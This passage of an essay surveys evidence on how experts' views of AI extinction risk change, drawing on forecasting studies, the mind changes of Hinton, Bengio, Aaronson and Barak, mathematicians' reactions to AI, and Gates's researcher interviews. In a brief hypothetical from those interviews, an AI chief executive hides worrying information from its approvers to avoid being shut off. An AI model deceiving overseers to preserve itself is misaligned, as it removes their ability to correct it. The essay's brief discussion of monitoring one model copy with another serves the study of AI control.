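| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15 per cent chance and Yael 31.5 per cent, which the researchers combined into 22.2 per cent. The gap would be 30.3 points with the finding and 19.2 without it, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the study's logarithmic measure, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35 per cent. The similar 5 per cent figure in the earlier example described how much one person would learn.

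The table also shows why the best crux closes so little of the gap. If testers find the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael end up further apart, because Yael's estimate rises by almost eight points and Blake's by two-hundredths of a point. They come closer only if testers find nothing, and then because Yael worries less. Not every sceptic was as unmoved as Blake. The median sceptic would go from 0.1 to 1 per cent after such a finding, a tenfold rise, but gave it only a 1 per cent chance of happening. (Whether real demonstrations do change experts' minds is a question for the next section.)

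People also interpret the same event differently. One sceptic, "James", thought the models might only barely pass the test and that people would respond by strengthening their safeguards. Some concerned participants would find the result reassuring, because it would mean someone was testing models well enough to notice. And 2030 is seven decades before 2100, so even knowing everything about the next few years might leave most of the question unanswered.

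Several popular topics of debate were useless as cruxes. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4 per cent a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release. Another was whether at least 40 per cent of a hypothetical panel of evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complex-systems scientists would endorse instrumental convergence. This suggests that endorsements from eminent outsiders may do little to persuade either group. Whether AI would solve new problems in mathematics also had no value for the median sceptic. These were ten-minute forecasts, and the researchers suspect that poor wording explains some of the zeros.

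### Whose change of mind would count

For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more. The concerned group would learn most if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would learn nothing from that. One sceptic, "Gus", explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

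If someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is a likelier reason for experts to follow their peers than tribal loyalty, though they could not separate it from social pressure. Either way, a famous alignment researcher may be a poor messenger for a sceptical economist, who might learn more from another economist's change of mind.

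Participants were not very good at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned forecasters often expected policy questions to make little difference, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of policy. Another question was about two separate incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37 per cent. When the group spent about an hour on a version of the question, the median answer was 17 per cent, below the 25 per cent they had started with. An expert who names a crux in conversation gives the advocate a useful lead, but may not change their mind even if that crux is settled in the advocate's favour.

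### A disagreement about dates and extinction

Although their headline numbers differed, both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant areas. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450, while three sceptics answered "never". Some sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that machines would gain physical skills more slowly than mental ones.

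The definition of existential catastrophe also widened the gap. It covered extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. AI could take permanent control of a large, surviving human population without meeting this definition. When the researchers asked about a broader set of harms before 2100, including a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being, the medians were 35 per cent for the concerned group and 7.6 per cent for the sceptics. This narrowed the gap from a factor of about 200 to less than five. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 40 and 30 per cent. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary found the focus on extinction confusing for this reason, and thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

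Part of the disagreement remains whatever the wording. The two sides' median estimates were 32 and 1 per cent for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

But several sceptics did not see their low risk estimates as a reason to relax. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," wrote Gus. Another thought a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. Someone who wants such an expert to criticise the argument, work on safeguards or support a student may not need to change the expert's estimate.

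### What a larger tournament found

The sceptics came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. It covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. The domain experts included published AI researchers, but also graduate students and existential risk researchers at think tanks.

Participants in the tournament had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Critics objected that few participants could make the case for AI risk well and that discussion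 had tailed off, which is partly why the institute ran the smaller, more intensive study in 2023.

By September 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the domain experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across that result and three benchmarks for language models, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

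A concerned advocate could cite the Olympiad result as evidence. The experts had rated it 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had, so a neutral observer should now trust the experts somewhat more on the pace of AI. The benchmark results add support, but less than independent evidence would, because all four reflect the same rapid progress. They also bear mainly on whether AI will become very capable. The sceptics in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI by 2100 but doubted that it would lead to extinction.

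Across all the resolved questions in the accuracy check, experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, so a good forecasting record is so far no reliable guide to who is right about extinction.

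### Settings in which people do move

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued to an audience at Harvard that advanced AI threatens human extinction. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered counterarguments from the moderator, physicist Greg Kestin, and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin wrote, compares the answers 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

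| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The less people knew beforehand, the more likely they were to become more worried. None of the ten self-described experts became more worried, and two became less worried. The study can't show that expertise makes people resist the argument, though. The experts began about as worried as everyone else, so they were not sceptics resisting persuasion, and two people are too few to establish a downward trend. Most had presumably heard the case before, so hearing it again should change their views little.

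"Expert level" was the highest answer to a survey question asking how much people had heard or read about the argument that AI could pose an existential risk. A distinguished chemist who had read one article on the subject would count as a near-newcomer. Many established academics are probably near-newcomers too, which may encourage advocates. But only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers, and the second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous.

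Research on conspiracy theories suggests that argument can move even stubborn believers. Earlier experiments found that a conversation with an AI system that answered each person's own reasons with facts substantially and durably reduced their belief. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that this also works when people think they are talking to a human. But the participants were not domain experts, and many conspiracy theories make claims about past events that people can check. An advocate of AI risk can also address a person's own reasons, but no one can yet check whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

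Scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations in their own fields also report changing their beliefs more than the forecasters did. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent described some change of belief, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Few abandoned their original theory, but many said they now knew when it held and when their opponent's did. These are self-reports, which may flatter the scholars. But the scholars also had an advantage over the forecasters, because their joint studies could produce new data on the point in dispute, whereas the forecasters mostly had discussion and reading.

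### Why confident people resist

Sceptics may be unmoved because they are reasoning well. A long argument can fail at any step, and skilled forecasters have learned to distrust scenarios that require many specific things to happen. Blake had seen plausible scenarios turn out wrong because the world is complicated. "Stella", a concerned participant asked to summarise the other side's best points, wrote of long theoretical arguments: "As a reference class, these types of arguments are often wrong."

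"Teshi" gave the clearest version of the concerned group's reply. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. Five steps at 80 per cent each give about 33 per cent, which is the chance of extinction under the first method and the chance of survival under the second. The multiplication is correct in both cases, and the dispute is about what happens by default. Sceptics tended to start from a world that changes slowly, and concerned participants from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. Neither starting point follows from facts about AI alone, which may be why exchanging such facts did so little to change minds.

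A related explanation is that experts remember past hype. Blake compared AI risk scenarios with Y2K, the widely feared failure of computers at the start of the year 2000, though the comparison is disputable because engineers had spent years repairing the systems. "Ash", another sceptic, observed that new technology usually takes longer to catch on than people expect. Such scepticism has a mixed record in the 2022 tournament, where forecasters were too cautious about AI but too optimistic about clean technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts. Few people could have known in 2022 that it was right to discount enthusiasts' claims about carbon capture but wrong to discount those about language models.

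The evidence that expertise itself makes people closed-minded is fragile, though critics of experts often prefer this less flattering explanation. In 2015 the psychologist Victor Ottati and colleagues named the effect "earned dogmatism", proposing that society allows experts to be more dogmatic and that people who feel like experts act accordingly. They made ordinary participants feel more or less expert, for example by giving them an easy or a difficult quiz about politics, and those who felt more expert reported being less open to other views. The psychologist Robert Calin-Jageman repeated some of these experiments in 2018 and found the effect with some ways of making people feel expert but not with others. The finding also concerns a temporary feeling, such as having just done well in a quiz, which is very different from a professor's decades of testing ideas against evidence. Expertise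 in AI also cannot explain the resistance of the sceptics in the 2023 study, because most of them had none.

Status may also matter. A professor who has publicly dismissed AI risk has something to lose by taking it up, and career incentives may also discourage it. The superforecasters had less at stake, since the study identified them only by aliases and they had no academic position on AI to defend, yet they hardly changed their views either. Professors may still be protecting their reputations, but confident people can hold their position without that motive. An advocate who assumes vanity is likely to miss a real objection, such as distrust of long arguments, the explanation for which the sceptics gave the most detailed reasons.

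### Does science advance one funeral at a time?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins acceptance less because its opponents are convinced than because they eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time". If he was right, there would be little point in talking to senior sceptics.

In 1978, the philosopher David Hull and two colleagues, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, tested the idea that scientific disputes end only when the opponents of a new theory die. They studied British scientists' reactions to Darwin's theory of evolution, comparing the ages of those who had accepted it within about ten years of *On the Origin of Species* with the ages of those who had not. Older scientists were somewhat slower to accept evolution, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance.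 This is a single historical case, and Darwin's supporters had a great deal of evidence, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found a pattern closer to Planck's picture when they studied areas of the life sciences in which an eminent researcher had died early. The researcher's former collaborators published less in the area afterwards, while non-collaborators published markedly more. In the working-paper version, which covered 452 such deaths, articles by non-collaborators increased by an average of 8.6 per cent. These additional articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and they drew on a different body of earlier research.

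These results are compatible with Hull's. Hull and his colleagues looked at whether individual scientists changed their minds, while Azoulay and colleagues looked at who entered a field, and suggest that outsiders hesitate to challenge its leaders while those leaders are alive. A leader who is willing to change their mind could still discourage newcomers just by being respected. The working paper also found that intellectual, social and resource barriers keep outsiders away, and that they enter only areas where outside ideas meet less hostility.

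An increase of 8.6 per cent is real but modest, and the life sciences may differ from computer science or economics. If the pattern does carry over, an eminent sceptic's opinion may affect AI risk research less directly than by discouraging younger researchers from working on the subject. Respected figures within AI safety could likewise discourage people from challenging the field's assumptions.

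## What changed the minds of well-known experts, and what did not

The neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. By the summer of 2023, Hinton and Bengio were warning that AI might wipe out humanity, while LeCun, who had seen the same systems, was publicly arguing that they were wrong. Hinton and Bengio have described what changed their minds. So have Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, two theoretical computer scientists who took up safety work while rejecting much of the usual case for it.

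### Hinton and the speed of digital learning

Hinton long thought that computer models were less powerful than the human brain, MIT Sloan reported from a 2023 conference where he spoke. In an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted, he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and now thought they were very close to doing so. He left Google that spring to speak freely about the danger.

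One of Hinton's main reasons for changing his mind was that digital computers can share knowledge much faster than people can, according to Bengio's summary of a talk Hinton gave at Cambridge in May 2023. People share knowledge mostly through language, and speech carries about 39 bits of information per second. Digital computers calculate exactly and exchange data far faster, so many copies of a model can learn from different material and pool the results. Hinton concluded that a machine built only on the principles of human intelligence would still become superhuman.

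OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 175 billion adjustable numbers, or 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Reading them aloud at the speed of speech would take about 2,300 years, while a network link that carries 100 billion bits per second could send them in 28 seconds. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because a teacher can explain an idea without describing every connection in their brain, but no group of people can merge what they have learned in half a minute.

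This reasoning supports the claim that AI will surpass people. It doesn't show that such an AI would seek power or that people would fail to control it, which are separate steps in the argument. Hinton also worried that nobody would be able to limit AI development, but that is a judgement about companies and governments, and his work on neural networks gives him no special authority on them.

### Bengio, who already knew the argument

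Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, from August 2023, gives the fullest account of an expert's change of mind. For most of his career he had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. Around 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines whose aims differ from theirs. Bengio understood the argument and thought it deserved attention, but only as a concern for the distant future. He was glad that others studied safety, and he carried on with his own research.

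When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed. He had spent years trying to get neural networks to reason deliberately, which he considered the main missing ingredient. GPT-4 was visibly better at this, probably with no fundamental change in design, only more computing power and more or better training. He had also been working on his own method, which might close the rest of the gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

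He then signed an open letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio encountered the argument about four years before he acted on it. He accepted that superhuman machines could be dangerous, but he thought they were too far off to matter until ChatGPT changed his mind. An advocate who talked to him in 2020 would probably have thought the conversation had failed. It is impossible to say whether reading Russell's book made any difference, since Bengio might have reached the same view in 2023 without it.

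Bengio also described his own resistance. He had built his career and identity on the belief that his research was good for humanity, and accepting the argument meant asking whether it was. He wrote that people in this position tend to brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments, and that he had been "looking the other way" too. Thinking about his 20-month-old grandchild made this harder. TIME reported that he needed all winter and much of the spring to begin to adjust.

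Bengio's account describes only his own feelings, so it doesn't show why other experts disagree. He said that biases probably still affected his thinking, and he asked people with strong views on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty. The same kind of explanation could also apply to experts who became concerned about AI risk, since a famous scientist who issues a warning gains attention and a new sense of purpose.

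He also offered a less personal explanation for the disagreement, which was that two people can agree on the odds and still disagree about what caution requires. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 per cent and thought the cautious course was to play it down. His colleague Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. The sceptical forecasters who called a 1 per cent risk high had noticed the same kind of disagreement.

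### Aaronson, who wanted a question he could answer

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had known the argument for AI risk since about 2005 but had kept his distance. In *OpenAI!*, a blog post from June 2022, he recalled often doubting that AI would destroy the world anytime soon. He also could not see what anyone could usefully do about the danger yet, even if it was real.

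Later that year he explained this objection in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He argued that a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to make progress, because otherwise researchers can't tell when they have made a mistake. AI alignment seemed to him to have neither, and he feared that people in such a field would end up working on whatever its leaders called important.

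By 2022 both conditions had begun to change. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 were far from superhuman, but researchers could test safety measures on them. Paul Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's, had helped lay the foundations of a mathematical theory. Aaronson had also changed his mind about the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that sheer computing power would produce intelligence. Early in his career he had thought it about the stupidest thesis he had ever heard, but he now admitted that Kurzweil had been much closer to the truth than most people expected.

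An invitation prompted Aaronson to start working on AI safety months before ChatGPT was released. Readers of his blog had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment, and he replied that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and had an unusual angle on. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask if Aaronson was serious. Aaronson took a year's leave to work on the theory of AI safety, kept 30 per cent of his time for his quantum research centre, and planned to return to teaching afterwards.

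Aaronson did not adopt the views of the people who had urged him to worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of them, had by then concluded that humanity was almost certainly doomed, while Aaronson had become more hopeful about making progress. Aaronson admitted that concern for his reputation had made him wait until he could point to GPT-3 if anyone criticised him for taking the subject seriously. He thought this was a sensible rule for joining a fringe field, but conceded that his reasoning might be self-serving. When readers suspected that OpenAI wanted only his name, he replied that he couldn't prove otherwise and that they would have to judge him by his work.

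### Barak, whose job changed more than his views

Boaz Barak, a professor of computer science at Harvard, joined OpenAI's alignment work after publicly criticising one of the field's central scenarios. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, he and Edelman expected AI to surpass people in many technical fields within a few decades, but argued that the case for loss of control rested on assumptions the evidence did not support.

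They mainly argued that people facing a scheming AI would have the help of their own powerful AI tools, which would have only short-term goals. They also argued that the world is too chaotic for extra intelligence to help much with long-range strategy. As tentative evidence, they cited Swedish army test scores, on which the heads of large companies averaged 6.7 and doctors 7.4. The scores suggest that societies don't choose their leaders for intelligence alone, but they are little evidence of what a planner far cleverer than any human could do.

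In April 2023 Barak gave his deep learning students a three-hour lecture on AI safety, which he discussed in *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023). The first claim in his *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) was that "AI safety will not be solved on its own". By 2026 he was working on alignment at OpenAI while keeping his Harvard chair.

Barak still doubted that current models have hidden long-term plans. In forum comments, he observed that no professor would ask a student to supervise his twin brother's exam, yet AI companies routinely use one copy of a model to monitor another. He thought this works because each copy does the task it is given and has no agenda to share with the other. He said it would undermine this reassurance if models started to show the same persistent goals in every role, or if companies deployed a model as one entity that talks to everyone and keeps the full context, rather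 than as many separate copies that each see only part of it.

This is much the same idea as the earlier essay's, in which limited AI systems help people keep a dangerous one in check. Barak acknowledges that his job at OpenAI makes him biased. But he began working on the problem without first accepting that a takeover was likely, so an advocate who insisted on that point would have been arguing for something he didn't need to believe to start work.

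### Experts who saw the same evidence and disagreed

In June 2023 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, publicly debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto. LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun thought language models lacked much of what human-level intelligence requires, and Mitchell thought the disaster scenarios lacked evidence. Both knew the subject well, and Mitchell had written a book about what AI could and could not do.

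The three laureates may have split because ChatGPT was stronger evidence for some of them than for others. Bengio thought deliberate reasoning was the main thing missing, so he had to revise his timeline when GPT-4 made progress on it. LeCun thought AI also needed to understand the physical world and plan in it, which a better chatbot did not demonstrate. He acted on this belief at the end of 2025, when he left Meta to start a company that would build AI on a different principle. LeCun's and Mitchell's statements in 2023 do not settle how either should judge the far more capable systems of late 2026.

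Experts who change their minds also attract more attention than those who don't, because a pioneer who turns against his own life's work makes a good story. If a thousand eminent scientists had tried ChatGPT and only a handful had changed their minds, that handful would have produced the same interviews and essays. These accounts therefore can't show how often experts change their minds, or whether the same evidence made others less worried.

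People may also misremember or simplify why they changed their minds. According to TIME, Bengio had a "visceral" reaction when he encountered ChatGPT, but he wrote in his own essay that he first looked for its mistakes and became impressed over a month or two. In June 2022, Aaronson emphasized the invitation and his wish for an answerable question, while in his lecture that autumn he stressed that researchers could now run experiments. All these reasons may be true, but we can't know whether he would have gone to OpenAI if one of them had been missing.

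### How far a whole panel moved

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel avoids part of this problem, because its members answer whether or not they have an interesting story to tell. In the summer of 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale for technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10.

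| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from 264 people who answered both times. Seventy-four per cent of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15 per cent rose by more than that and 11 per cent fell by more. One level is a wide margin, because it separates electricity from agriculture. Some participants in the 74 per cent may therefore have changed their views considerably. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 per cent.

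Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups' averages fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, over nine months of news, reflection and further survey questions. Eight weeks of structured argument in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had left most of its participants' disagreement in place. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the 2023 study was about existential catastrophe and this question was only about importance.

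The scale measures how large an impact experts expect, not whether it will be good or bad. Electricity and agriculture score highly, and few people would give up either. In the same survey, 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. An expert who moves from level 8 to level 9 may therefore have become more hopeful rather than more afraid. The survey also closed before most of that year's striking results in mathematics.

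### When AI reached mathematics

Hinton, Bengio and Aaronson all changed their minds after AI did something that surprised them as specialists. If such surprises are what make experts worry, many mathematicians should have become worried in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

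Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, describes fellow mathematicians who are excited, angry or grieving about AI, and admits to all three feelings. Baker expects AI to become at least as creative as the best living mathematicians, and asks what will then happen to graduate students, hiring committees and the culture of the subject. Baker's colleague Josephine Yu fears that AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation". Extinction comes up in only two of the post's 20 numbered points. Baker is angry that AI companies are racing to build technology they call extremely risky, and mentions an Anthropic employee who resigned over this. Baker nevertheless remains "cautiously optimistic".

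Other mathematicians and computer scientists reacted in different ways. Kevin Hartnett's profile of the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman, *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), sets Tsimerman's predictions against the more hopeful view of Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit discussed the same news on his blog in July, and John Baez, another mathematical physicist, added to his own views in Azimuth's *Interview with Micah Zarin* (2026). The following month Barak published *Math after AI* (2026). Capability and danger are separate questions in their comments:

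| Person | On AI's ability in mathematics | A main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimerman | Will do mathematics better than mathematicians within two years | AI that kills most or all people, and the end of the profession |
| Baker | Will soon be as creative as the best people, or more so | Students, mathematical culture and the companies' conduct |
| Tao | Can serve as a powerful assistant | AI solutions that don't help the field develop |
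| Barak | Undeniably makes significant contributions | Risks to people that go well beyond their profession |
| Woit | Has done nothing new and important that he would care about, so far | Norms for crediting other people's ideas |
| Baez | If it comes to understand more than people do, "so be it" | Wasted energy, layoffs and oligarchs' profits |

The experts in the table chose to write or speak publicly, so it can't show what most of their colleagues think. But it does show that an expert can be deeply impressed by AI and worry mainly about something other than extinction. Tao, as Baker quotes him, worries that mathematics as a whole may lose if AI supplies answers too early and companies hide how it got them, because mathematicians pose hard problems largely for the ideas people develop while trying to solve them. Someone could share this worry and still think AI is safe. At the other extreme,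 Woit has spent no time using the new tools, and he allows that his judgement may be "just a matter of time".

Tsimerman's case most closely resembles those of Hinton and Bengio. In July 2026 he won the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, and announced that he would join OpenAI to work on safety. He had also stopped taking graduate students because he did not know whether the careers they were training for would still exist. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, presents the unit distance result as the direct trigger. Tsimerman was one of the nine mathematicians who checked it, and he had once tried the same approach but gave up because it took too long.

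The dates don't quite fit that explanation. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that Tsimerman co-wrote a paper in 2025 on "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all people. His worry about extinction therefore came before the result that supposedly caused it. The result may have persuaded him that time was short, or that problem-solving would soon lose its appeal for him. Woit adds other possible motives, such as OpenAI's pay and having no greater prize left to win after the Fields Medal. Tsimerman told the *Toronto Star* that AI safety is the most important question of our time, and that a machine learning laboratory is the best place for him to work on it. Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reports that his decision drew harsh criticism.

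An academic mathematician who is worried about extinction writes in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum post from September 2026, that most colleagues who feel doomed fear for their jobs. The mathematician also writes that some leading mathematicians are going to OpenAI "without even having considered x-risk for five minutes" (x-risk is short for existential risk). If that is right, AI's success in mathematics has led some people to build more capable systems and others to work on making them safe. This is one person's impression, and the mathematicians concerned may have thought about the risk more than a colleague could see.

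The same mathematician reports persuading about 20 personal contacts that the probability of doom is above 5 per cent, by explaining the argument when the subject came up and recommending *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. That threshold is modest, since 5 per cent was already the median answer among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. There is also no count of the people who heard the same argument and stayed below 5 per cent. Colleagues responded with incredulous stares in 2025 and still do in 2026, but they now also ask what they should do, and the mathematician has no good answer.

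## Choosing whom to approach and holding the first conversation

The worried mathematician persuaded colleagues by talking to them one at a time. Most of the evidence on such conversations comes from people who held many of them and described them afterward. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, Marius Hobbhahn spoke to between 100 and 200 academics, and Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 researchers to rate introductory readings. All three projects date from 2022, before ChatGPT changed opinion, and few of the people involved were senior professors. The newer evidence comes mainly from politicians.

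These accounts suggest an order for the work. The advocate chooses a person, decides who should speak to them and prepares examples from their field. In the conversation, the speaker asks questions first, then states the argument, invites objections and offers a next step.

### The 97 interviews

In February and March 2022 Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers by video for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 of them at random from 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, a similar conference, and found the other five through recommendations. The interviewees' median age was 30. Thirty-eight were doctoral students and 15 were professors, only three of them full professors.

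Gates started with open questions about the benefits and risks of AI, then asked when, if ever, AI might be able to do every current human job. Gates then presented two arguments, each with a story about an AI chief executive. In the alignment story, someone tells the AI to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, but nobody knows how to turn those wishes into a precise target. Gates asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended" and that this is dangerous. In the other story, the AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it off, so it leaves worrying information out of a memo to the people who must approve its plans. This story illustrated instrumental convergence, which Gates described without using the term, as the argument that such systems would have an incentive "to ensure that they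 are not shut off".

Opinion was divided on both arguments. Fifty-five people called the alignment argument valid at some point, and 55 said the same of the shutdown argument. But 58 of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument also called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both within an hour. Many were probably thinking aloud, so a single remark is poor evidence of a settled view.

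Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 (41 per cent) said yes. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 participants and 82 replied. Forty-two (51 per cent) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said the interview had led them to do something new at work. Of the 55 people who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 were open to it. Nearly all 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a more specific research question or better incentives.

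These results look better than they should, partly for reasons the interviewers gave. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved or frustrated whether they had changed their mind, and added the question only in later interviews. If none of the 39 people who weren't asked had changed their mind, the share who had would fall from 41 to 25 per cent. Gates also seldom asked people who had rejected the arguments whether they would work on alignment. One person labelled most of the answers in the transcripts, and nobody checked all the labels.

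Participants also weren't asked which way their beliefs had changed, so a researcher who left more convinced that the worry was silly could honestly have reported a lasting effect. They were replying to the person who had interviewed and paid them, which may have encouraged kind answers. The study had no comparison group, and AI kept improving between the interviews and the follow-up.

Getting people to talk was harder than these percentages suggest. The email invitation offered money for an interview about how researchers see AI and its future, and did not mention AI safety. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 per cent of the conference researchers responded, which favoured friendly people who had time, liked to help or wanted the money. If that is right, the 92 interviews took more than 1,800 invitations, and the people who reported a lasting effect were at most about 2 per cent of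 those invited. An advocate who isn't running a survey can't honestly use that email, and an invitation that states its purpose may attract different people.

### Whom to approach

Gates spent more than 40 hours looking for ways to predict how a conversation would go and found few, so it may be hard to tell in advance which experts will agree.

Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to have higher h-indices (a measure based on how many papers a person has published and how often others cite them) and to work at higher-ranked universities. The correlation with university rank was 0.37, which accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation. But Gates tested many correlations without correcting for the likelihood that some would look impressive by chance. Age made little difference, and neither did whether someone worked at a university or a company. People who worked on reinforcement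 learning, in which systems learn from rewards, seemed more sympathetic than people in computer vision, though Gates thought the results by subfield were too chaotic to trust.

Participants were rarely concerned unless they thought AGI would eventually arrive. Twenty-two per cent thought it never would. Gates asked a few of them whether they wanted to work on alignment, and none did. Probably fewer people rule out AGI today, but many respondents in Field's 2025 survey held a similar view, so it is still useful to ask about timelines early.

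Accepting the arguments did not mean that the interview would have an effect:

| Participants who answered the follow-up | People | Lasting effect on beliefs | New action at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 82 | 51% | 15% |
| Called the alignment argument valid | 47 | 45% | 19% |
| Never called it valid | 35 | 60% | 9% |
| Said they had not changed their mind | 19 | 37% | 0% |
| Did not want to work on alignment | 28 | 57% | 25% |
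| Were open to working on alignment | 11 | About the same | 0% |

People who had not accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect more often than those who had, perhaps because it was newer to them. None of the people who were open to alignment research reported doing anything new, while a quarter of those who had declined did. Groups this small can differ that much by chance, so the figures don't show that reluctance is a good sign. They are still a reason not to drop an expert who rejects the argument or to count on one who sounds keen.

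The best predictor of a lasting effect was whether people said during the interview that they had changed their mind (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). This is useful for deciding whom to contact again, but it comes too late to help choose whom to approach.

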